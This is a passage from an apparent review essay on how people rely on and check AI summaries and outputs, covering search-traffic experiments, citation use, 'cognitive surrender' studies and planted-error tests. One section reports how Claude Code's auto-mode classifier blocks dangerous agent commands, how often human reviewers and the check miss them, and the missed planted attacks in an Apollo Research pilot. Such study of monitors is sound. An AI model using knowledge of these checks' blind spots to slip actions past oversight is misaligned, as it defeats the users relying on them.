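At the end of the two weeks, participants rated Google search from 1 to 5. Overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it all averaged 4.0 or 4.1, whether or not people had seen summaries. More than 95% of both groups had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure if they had. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries reduced visits to websites without measurably improving users' experience.

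The summaries may have helped people more than the ratings suggest. Someone who gets an answer without clicking and someone who gets it with one click may both give a 4, even if the first saved a minute. The ratings also cover two weeks of searching, most of which involved no summary. But because they measure how people felt about the information, they could be high even if some of it was wrong.

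Google had argued that the visits its summaries still sent to websites were of higher quality. The June revision tested this. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports no measurable difference between the two groups in how long they stayed on a site, how often they left it quickly, or how often they returned to the search page. If summaries had removed mainly brief and pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Summaries seem to have also replaced some visits in which people would have spent time reading.

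Many people in the AI Mode group stopped using it. They uninstalled the extension far more often than the other two groups did, and some installed a different extension that forced Google back to its plain list of links. Those who remained made 0.36 clicks per search, and 70% of their searches led to no clicks, although Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as a single search. Their average ratings of AI Mode ranged from 2.9 to 3.2. People who disliked it were presumably more likely to leave, so the ratings would probably have been lower if everyone had stayed. The dropout also makes the click figures hard to interpret, because the people most willing to keep using a chatbot may be those who least want to visit websites.

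Other chatbots also send few people to sources. Liu cites a finding from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) that people visited another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because many people use ChatGPT for tasks with no source to open, such as drafting an email or fixing code.

The experiment covered only fairly active users of desktop computers. People could well open sources less often on phones because, as Chapekis and colleagues point out, a phone may show none of a summary's sources until the user taps "Show more".

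### An experiment at the Washington Post

An experiment at The Washington Post had a different result. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the test, which the newspaper ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched an AI search feature. Of the 37,561 readers who used the site's search box during the test, 26,639 saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list with an AI answer above it, which cited up to five articles from the newspaper's archive.

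| Next action after a search | Ordinary results only | AI answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in the answer | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, while clicks on cited articles rose by 14. Part of this shift may come only from how clicks were labeled. Lee and colleagues classed an article as cited if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the same session, so a reader who opened it from the ordinary list could have counted as opening a cited source. The share of searches that led directly to any article doesn't depend on this label, and it fell from 52.9% to 46.4%.

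Readers who saw AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 6% more articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). These percentages include only articles whose topics the researchers could classify. When all articles are included, readers opened 19% fewer per search and 5% more overall.

The share of searches that led straight to another search doubled. People may have searched again because the answers made them curious or because the answers didn't answer their question, and the records don't show which.

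Lee and colleagues also report that total information consumption rose by 82% per reader, but they count an AI answer as consumed as soon as the page displays it and give it the same weight as an opened article. They acknowledge that they measured what the site provided, not how fully anyone read it. Displayed answers account for about 93% of the increase. The increase is much smaller when measured in words. The articles that readers opened and the answers they saw came to 1,953 words per reader, 14% more than the 1,710 in the other group. The answers contributed only 126 of those words.

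The time records give some idea of how much people read. Both groups spent about 0.15 seconds per word on article pages, or 400 words a minute. At Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words a minute, they had time to read about 60% of the text, so they must have left many of the articles they opened partly unread. On search pages with an AI answer, readers spent 0.86 seconds per word of the answer, more than three times as long as reading it would take. They spent some of that time looking through the links, but most probably had time to read the full answer.

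Lee and colleagues did not design or run the experiment, and the newspaper did not disclose its assignment code or the share of readers it intended to assign to each group. The share who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for measurable differences barely changed the results. The newspaper identified readers by browser cookies, so someone who returned with a new cookie would have counted as a new reader.

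### Why the two experiments differ

In both experiments, people opened fewer pages per search when they saw an AI answer, about 40% fewer on Google and 19% fewer at the newspaper, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. They differ mainly in the number of searches, which rose at the newspaper and stayed about the same on Google.

Part of the reason may be that the two groups of searchers wanted different things. Google users often need a single fact, such as an address or a conversion from ounces to grams, and an answer may be enough for them. Someone who uses a newspaper's own search box has already chosen the publisher and probably came to read its journalism, so an answer may leave them wanting the story behind it. A follow-up search at the newspaper also leads to more of its own articles, whereas one on Google may lead to any site. Lee and colleagues warn that extra searches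 on an outside service such as Google may increase use of that service without sending publishers more readers.

Where links are placed may also affect whether people open them. The newspaper put up to five of its own articles with each answer, and 14.3% of searches led to a click on one of them. On Google, Pew Research Center recorded clicks on cited sources in 1% of visits. Agarwal and Sen, in a later account of their experiment, reported that about 8% of all clicks were on links to cited sources. These figures are shares of different totals (searches, visits and clicks), and neither experiment changed only the position of the links.

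Some of the additional searches may also have come from people trying out a new feature, since The Washington Post ran its test before the public launch. In contrast, Google had been showing AI Overviews to US users for more than a year and a half by January 2026. A longer experiment at the newspaper would show whether the extra searching lasted.

### Visits to Wikipedia

Browser extensions record a small number of people's browsing in detail. A website's own records cover far more visits but don't include what each visitor saw on the search page. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Wikipedia's traffic records. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while most readers of the German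 and French editions live in Europe. If summaries replace visits, search traffic to English articles should have fallen more than search traffic to the same articles in German and French.

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in another. For 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, average monthly visits from search engines between May and December 2024 were 84.3% of their earlier level in English and 89.2% in German. That is a fall of about 5.5% in English relative to German (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945), and the full model gives 5.45%. For 530,873 pairs of English and French articles, the relative fall was 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

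The Wikipedia figure is much smaller than the 40% from the browser experiment, but it measures something different. The experiment compared searches where a summary appeared or would have appeared. The Wikipedia figure is an average over all search visits, including those from countries without AI Overviews, from other search engines, and from searches that produced no summary. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, their visits from search would have dropped by about 14%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Wikipedia may lose less than other sites, and that the experiment's volunteers were relatively active and knowledgeable users.

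The method assumes that traffic in the different languages would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. The estimate remains clearly negative only if any later departure from that pattern is no more than 40% of the largest earlier change for German, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

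Some sites may benefit from AI summaries. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared Reddit communities that AI Overviews can cite with sexually explicit ones that Google excludes. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, comments and the number of commenters both rose after AI Overviews appeared. They suggest that Reddit benefits because it often ranks low in ordinary results but high among the sources that summaries cite. The increase doesn't show that people were checking the summaries, since they may have visited Reddit to join a discussion.

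### What a missing click can mean

People can leave the sources unopened for different reasons and still have identical browsing records. Suppose three people search for whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug, and all three close the browser without opening a source. The first is satisfied because the summary is correct and matches what a pharmacist told them last year. The second glances at the summary, loses interest and decides to ask a doctor at their next appointment. The third trusts a summary that leaves out a warning that applies to them, and takes the tablet.

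Many searches end without a click even when no AI summary is shown. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, 72 of every 100 searches with a summary led to no click, compared with 54 of every 100 when the extension hid the summary. The summary therefore caused a net increase of about 18 zero-click searches per 100. This increase measures lost visits but not reliance, because some people who would not have clicked either way may still have read and believed the summary, when otherwise they would have read a line under a search result or given up.

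It is often reasonable not to open a source, for example when searching for a museum's opening hours. We can't tell from the browsing records whether readers click too little, because the records don't include how often the summaries were wrong or how much harm the errors did.

Participants who said at the start that they trusted AI-generated information made about 0.1 fewer clicks per search when summaries were available. But hiding the summaries did not reliably raise their clicks more than other people's. The difference was clearer for people who were comfortable using AI tools. Hiding the summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search for them and 0.15 for everyone else. Comfortable users may have been too trusting, or they may have been better at telling when a summary was good enough.

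Seeing links might discourage people from opening them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that references significantly increased trust in AI search results. Readers may take citations as a sign that somebody could check the answer, and so feel less need to check it themselves.

A click also doesn't prove that someone checked. Lee and colleagues note that readers may open an article to verify an answer, but also to get more detail or fill a gap. People can also check without clicking, by comparing the summary with the text under the ordinary results or with what they already know. But they can't compare it with a source page they haven't opened. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, people opened an outside page after only 28% of searches with a summary, so they can't have compared the summary with a newly opened page more often than that. Finding out how many of them did, and whether they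 noticed when the summary was wrong, takes a laboratory experiment in which the researcher knows what the errors are.

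## Laboratory experiments on people who read AI summaries

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can also record what people do on the AI answer's page, including whether they hover over a citation to preview it.

### Hovering and clicking on citations

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) compared nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as they stood in July 2025. They asked 12 undergraduates to use each one, study its answers and judge their accuracy. One question was why leaves change colour in the fall. The students got no instructions about the citations. On every chatbot, their rates of hovering over and clicking on citations were below 25%. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most of the chatbots still scored above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

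Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots or estimate a rate for the public. But their whole task was to judge accuracy, and they mostly did it without looking at the sources. Some may have relied on what they already knew about leaves. Opening the sources would not always have helped, because some of the 1,517 citations that Ouyang and Narechania examined led to pages that did not exist. The citations' average quality ranged from 11.65 to 15.48 out of 20, depending on the chatbot.

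The way a chatbot displays its sources makes some difference. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 US adults to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with a chatbot, and the instructions told them to use credible and accurate information. One group saw no sources. The other four groups each saw a different layout:

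- a collapsible list, which opened when the user pressed a button
- hover cards, which appeared when the mouse was over a citation
- a footer, which listed the sources below each answer
- a sidebar, which showed each source next to the passage that cited it.

The collapsible list drew the most clicks, at 0.85 per person, and the hover cards drew the fewest, at 0.32. People with the collapsible list sent an average of 4.7 messages, so even that layout produced only about one click for every five or six answers. He and Liu suggest that the hover cards gave people enough detail that clicking seemed unnecessary.

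People hovered far more over the footer and sidebar (26.7 and 24.0 times per person) than over the collapsible list (3.8) or the hover cards (5.2). This is weak evidence of reading, because a source card that is always on the screen registers a hover whenever the mouse crosses it, even if the person is on the way to the scroll bar.

### Who decides to verify

Some people check a chatbot's answers, and many of them seem to do so out of habit. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three for every participant. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other tool. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

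Eighty-two people visited at least one website other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. Only 54 checked some answers but not others, which is what one would expect of people who judged each answer on its merits.

People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots visited fewer websites. People visited more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and on balance it slightly lowered their accuracy.

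Visiting more websites did not make people's answers more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so someone who checked the wrong answer there would have found support for it. A search for a museum's opening hours should be much more useful, because the museum's own website is an authoritative source.

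People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. They may therefore have scored higher because people who use several AI tools are better at this kind of question, not because the tools helped them.

The chatbot's manner also affected people. About half of the participants had a version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The odds that they agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with a neutral version that gave the same facts. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust. The effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, so the result needs repeating.

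### What people learn and decide from a summary

He and Liu also asked participants about their knowledge of the topic before and after the task. When there were few citations, people with the footer or sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The difference shrank and then reversed as the number of citations rose. These are self-estimates rather than test scores. Seeing a list of sources they haven't read may remind people how much they don't know, in which case the lower estimates could be more accurate.

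People with the sidebar also moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were writing about. This was the only significant result among the eight that He and Liu report for agreement, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, citations can make a text more persuasive even when hardly anyone opens them.

A summary can also influence what people say they would buy. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), by Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, reports that people were 32% more likely to purchase a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the experiment had 70 participants, and those who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time,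 compared with 52.3% for those who read the original reviews. That is a gap of 31 percentage points and a relative increase of 60%, so the "32%" probably refers to percentage points.

The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. The experiment compared AI summaries with the original reviews, and a summary written by a person might have had the same effect, because it would also be shorter and tidier. The participants were not spending their own money. The researchers also picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the gap may not apply to ordinary reviews.

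An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), measured how often summaries changed the tone of a text, without using human participants. Four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, summarised 1,000 electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in about 22% of cases. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy, so the usual change in tone doesn't explain the experiment's result.

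A changed label doesn't always mean the summary misled anyone. In one example, a reviewer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage, and ended by saying they were returning it. The summary mentioned all three. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper who read only the summary would have understood the reviewer's verdict.

Live Science reported that the models also hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked about the reviews. In the earlier version of the paper, the hallucination figure was 57% and came from a separate test that asked models whether news items from after their training were true. That test did not measure how often summaries of product reviews contain made-up claims.

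### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

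In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

| Assistant | People consulted it | They followed it when they did | They answered correctly |
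|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% |
| Right | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Wrong | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the assistant followed four out of five of its wrong answers. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because people who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have reached it on their own. A better measure is the fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points. People consulted the assistant about half of the time, so if it made a difference only then, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those occasions.

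Access to the assistant nevertheless helped on average. Although it was wrong about half of the time, people who could consult it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If people had behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, they would have matched the score of those who worked alone when it was right 36% of the time, and answered 69% correctly when it was right 95% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

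People in these experiments were also poor at telling when the assistant had misled them. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall when it gave them more wrong answers. In a later experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

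In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their scores but barely changed how often they followed wrong answers (72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it).

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would judge the assistant's answers better if they had a reason to be careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the payments and feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

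Even so, these participants solved 46% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64% of the puzzles they did without it. Shaw and Nave always combined the payments with the feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. The feedback may have mattered a great deal, because people needed only a few puzzles to learn that the assistant was unreliable. Someone who reads a wrong summary at home usually gets no such feedback.

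The results seem to conflict with the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people gave AI predictions too little weight. But the fact-checkers saw a probability beside each statement, while the puzzle solvers saw a confident answer with a reason and no warning that it might be wrong. Most AI summaries present information the way the puzzle assistant did.

It is harder to establish whether people stopped thinking, as the word "surrender" suggests. Someone who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer immediately.

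### How often summaries are wrong

The harm from following AI text depends on how often the text is wrong. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong far more often than ordinary summaries are likely to be. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet produced from 13,777 political news articles. The articles came from 15 US outlets, and the researchers collected the summaries in February and March 2026.

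OpenAI's GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared every sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, meaning the article neither confirmed nor contradicted something in the sentence. To test the method, people also labelled 880 of the sentences, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

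Many of the errors were small. In the sample that people labelled, most of the contradictions attributed a statement or action to the wrong person or group. For example, a summary might report that two officials each made two claims when each had made only one. Some unverifiable sentences added background that was generally true, or came from another part of the web page. Only nine of the 880 sentences contained an entirely made-up claim, but each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained one.

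If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article and errors are independent, a ten-sentence summary has a 22% chance of containing at least one contradiction (1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). The 90 summaries in the sample averaged 9.8 sentences.

The 22% figure is probably somewhat too high because it assumes that errors occur independently. The same calculation predicts that every sentence would be supported in 15% of ten-sentence summaries (0.828¹⁰ ≈ 0.15). The actual shares were 12% for Chrome, 25% for Edge and 42% for Comet, an average of 26%. Errors therefore seem to cluster in some summaries, although differences in length and between browsers also affect the comparison. The human-labelled sample gives a similar upper limit, because its 19 contradicted sentences can have appeared in at most 19 of the 90 summaries (21%).

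A 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had more worrying findings about AI and news. Xia and colleagues cite it and an earlier BBC audit as evidence that chatbots can introduce factual errors, distort their sources or fail to attribute information correctly. They say their own results revise this pessimistic view, but the audits tested a different task from their study. A chatbot answering a question about the news has to find suitable sources, combine them and cite the right one for each claim. A browser summarising an open article already has its source, so it can't choose a bad one or confuse two reports of the same event.

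The audits also judged the text differently. People assessed the chatbots' answers, whereas Xia and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-5.5 and scored each sentence separately. Scoring by sentence makes the results look better than counting every answer that contains a fault. On average, 77% of Chrome's sentences were supported, but 88% of its summaries had at least one unsupported sentence.

Both audits can therefore be right about what they measured. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union audit is probably the closer comparison for someone who reads an AI summary at the top of a Google search, because most of those summaries draw on several sources. The 82.8% figure is for browser summaries of single news articles and shouldn't be generalized to all AI summaries.

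It also doesn't account for omissions. GPT-5.5 checked only the sentences in each summary, so a summary that left out an article's most important fact could still score 100%. The summaries also toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed any, and added anger to only 2% of those that didn't. Some readers will welcome a calmer text, but the anger may have been part of what the writer wanted to convey.

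### What readers lose by trusting a summary

Skipping the source is often sensible at these error rates. Suppose an article takes four minutes to read, its summary has a 22% chance of containing a contradiction, and anyone who reads the article will notice it. Reading the article to check the summary is then worth the time only if missing a contradiction would lose the reader more than about 18 minutes on average (4 / 0.22). Most people will lose nothing if a summary attributes a quotation to the wrong senator, but a journalist who repeats the error could have to publish a correction and apologize, so a journalist should read the article.

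The calculation treats every summary as equally risky, because readers usually have no better information. Of 1,000 such summaries, about 220 would contain a contradiction. Reading all the articles would take 4,000 minutes, while reading only the articles behind those 220 summaries would take 880. Checking would take far less time if people could tell which summaries were faulty, but the experiments suggest they can't. Yazan and colleagues found that people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, and Shaw and Nave found that people were just as confident in both cases.

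In the audit, Chrome's assistant sometimes returned a plausible but faulty summary when a news site had blocked the researchers' automated visit with a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human. The researchers had to use screenshots to identify these cases, and they discarded 628 Chrome summaries because a CAPTCHA was on the screen. An ordinary reader would also see the CAPTCHA and have reason to be suspicious, but could not detect the problem from the summary alone.

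Readers who can't tell which summaries are faulty can still choose which ones to check by how much is at stake, since they usually know what they will use the answer for. This way they will miss some serious errors, because they may not realise until later that a fact matters.

### Paid participants and questions that don't matter

Most participants in these experiments were doing a paid task on a subject someone else had chosen, which could make them less careful than they would be in their own lives. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour, plus a bonus of about 10 pence per question for accuracy. At that hourly rate, participants earned 10 pence in 29 seconds, so someone who cared only about money had little reason to open several websites. A person who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together has a much stronger reason to check.

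Being in an experiment can also make people more careful. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues had a search button and knew that a browser extension was recording the sites they visited. About 68% of them visited at least one non-AI website, although the payment hardly justified the effort. In everyday Google searches, people open an outside page after only about a quarter of the searches that show a summary. Most people who began the study also dropped out when they learned that they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed may behave differently from those who left.

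Yazan and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, made about half of the assistant's answers wrong in their experiments to get enough errors to study. People who see that many errors may become suspicious, especially if they get feedback. People with a more reliable assistant might therefore follow a larger share of its wrong answers, though they would see far fewer of them. An experiment with a realistic error rate would need many more participants or much longer sessions to produce the same number of errors.

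The puzzles are also easier to check than summaries. Anyone can verify the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, but a reader who doubts a sentence in a news summary has to find the relevant passage in the article, and may need some knowledge of the subject to see that the two conflict. Professionals who check AI drafts have that knowledge and a duty to use it, so results from paid volunteers may not apply to them.

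## Experiments that plant errors for reviewers to find

Several experiments have planted errors for professionals and paid volunteers to find, and measured the share they caught. This catch rate depends on the errors as well as the reviewers. Reviewers will probably catch a higher share of misspelt names than of plausible but wrong doses. The catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms (sound outputs that the reviewer rejects), because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

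### Doctors and replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through a website, and AI tools now draft some of the replies. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area took part in a simulation. Each had 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the faults were:

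- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply that was still wrong.

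Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, and another four to eight edited the draft but left the fault in it. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have been wrongly reassured by those edited replies.

Afterwards, 19 of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty reply. What they had noticed helps explain their opinion. A physician who caught only one of the four faults would have noticed one bad draft in 18, an apparent error rate of about 6%, when the real rate was 22%.

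Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That can be only part of the explanation, since the session had just 18 messages and 22% of the drafts contained errors. The kind of error probably mattered too. Nothing in the reply about stomach viruses looks wrong by itself. To see the problem, the physician has to go back to the patient's message and think of ketoacidosis, which is harder with a plausible explanation already on the screen. Only five of the 20 did so. But at least 13 also missed the misspelt drug name, which they could have caught without making a diagnosis.

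With 20 participants, these rates are imprecise. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 49%. The physicians also knew that no patient would receive the replies.

### One dangerous command

Programmers who use coding agents have to review many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment that compared human reviewers with an automated check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows permission prompts in manual mode. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems.

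Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case. The automated check then judged the same commands.

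| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the check stopped 89.0%. Together they would have stopped 89.6% (943 commands), so adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points.

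The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 (13.6%). The commands that the check missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too. In practice, a person working behind the check might do even worse, because the check would already have removed most of the dangerous commands and the remaining ones would be very rare. People might do better if the check sent them only the commands it classified with low confidence, similar to how Agarwal and colleagues divided the work in their fact-checking experiment, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

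About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Research on vigilance and rare targets would lead us to expect this fall. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses in any case, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

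One objection is that the testers had nothing to lose, since nobody has to rebuild a practice environment if a command wipes it. The loss L in the cost-benefit formula was close to zero, so approving without reading was a sensible way to finish the job. A developer who might lose a week's work has a much better reason to read the prompt, and also knows which files matter. Being watched may have made the testers more careful, but they had no way of knowing that the experiment was about permission prompts.

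*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this objection some support. Among the studies it reviews, the four that found no automation bias all had experts doing tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues are a counterexample, at least as far as expertise goes, because they missed two-thirds of the faults even though the task was one they do at work.

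Anthropic also had a product to justify. It tested its own check and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. A check is likely to do well on the sort of command its designers had in mind. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides some outside evidence on the catch rate. In a pilot with Anthropic, it planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, close to the 11% it missed in the experiment. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, though, so they don't represent what a coding agent does by accident.

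Even if developers working on their own projects stopped four times as large a share of dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop 54%, still well below the check's 89%. These objections therefore probably don't change which did better, but they do make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch a dangerous command at work. Anthropic reports that developers approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and most of those are probably harmless. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

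### Checking a figure with its source in view

People catch many more errors when the source is on the same screen and they are asked directly whether the AI system is right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans recruited through Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

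The researchers wrote the figures by hand and modelled the errors on those that language models had made in earlier work. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three were a warm-up, with figures that were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven had a wrong figure.

Participants caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as the figure for a different year. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Someone can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but applying a rule requires understanding what the numbers mean. The error involving the child's ketoacidosis was also of this harder kind and had a similar catch rate of 25%.

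About 79% of participants wrongly rejected a sound figure from a BlackBerry report. The figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly, compared with the 57% they would have got right by rejecting all seven.

Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions, and two of the changes made no real difference. People who had seen three wrong figures at the start were no better at catching later errors than people who had seen three right ones. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help either. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payments together with immediate feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. Beck and colleagues offered money without feedback, so feedback may have made the difference, although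 their bonus was small and few people could expect to win it.

The third change was to make half of the participants type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra typing made people reluctant to object. Many review screens also make objecting more work than approving, since a reviewer can approve a draft with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it.

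A week before the task, some participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics also rejected more of the sound figures, but this barely reduced their overall accuracy because most of the figures were wrong. If only two in 100 had been wrong, the same suspicion could have made them less accurate than everyone else, so the results are weak grounds for hiring sceptics as reviewers.

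People spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one. A manager could not have told from time records which errors people had caught.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

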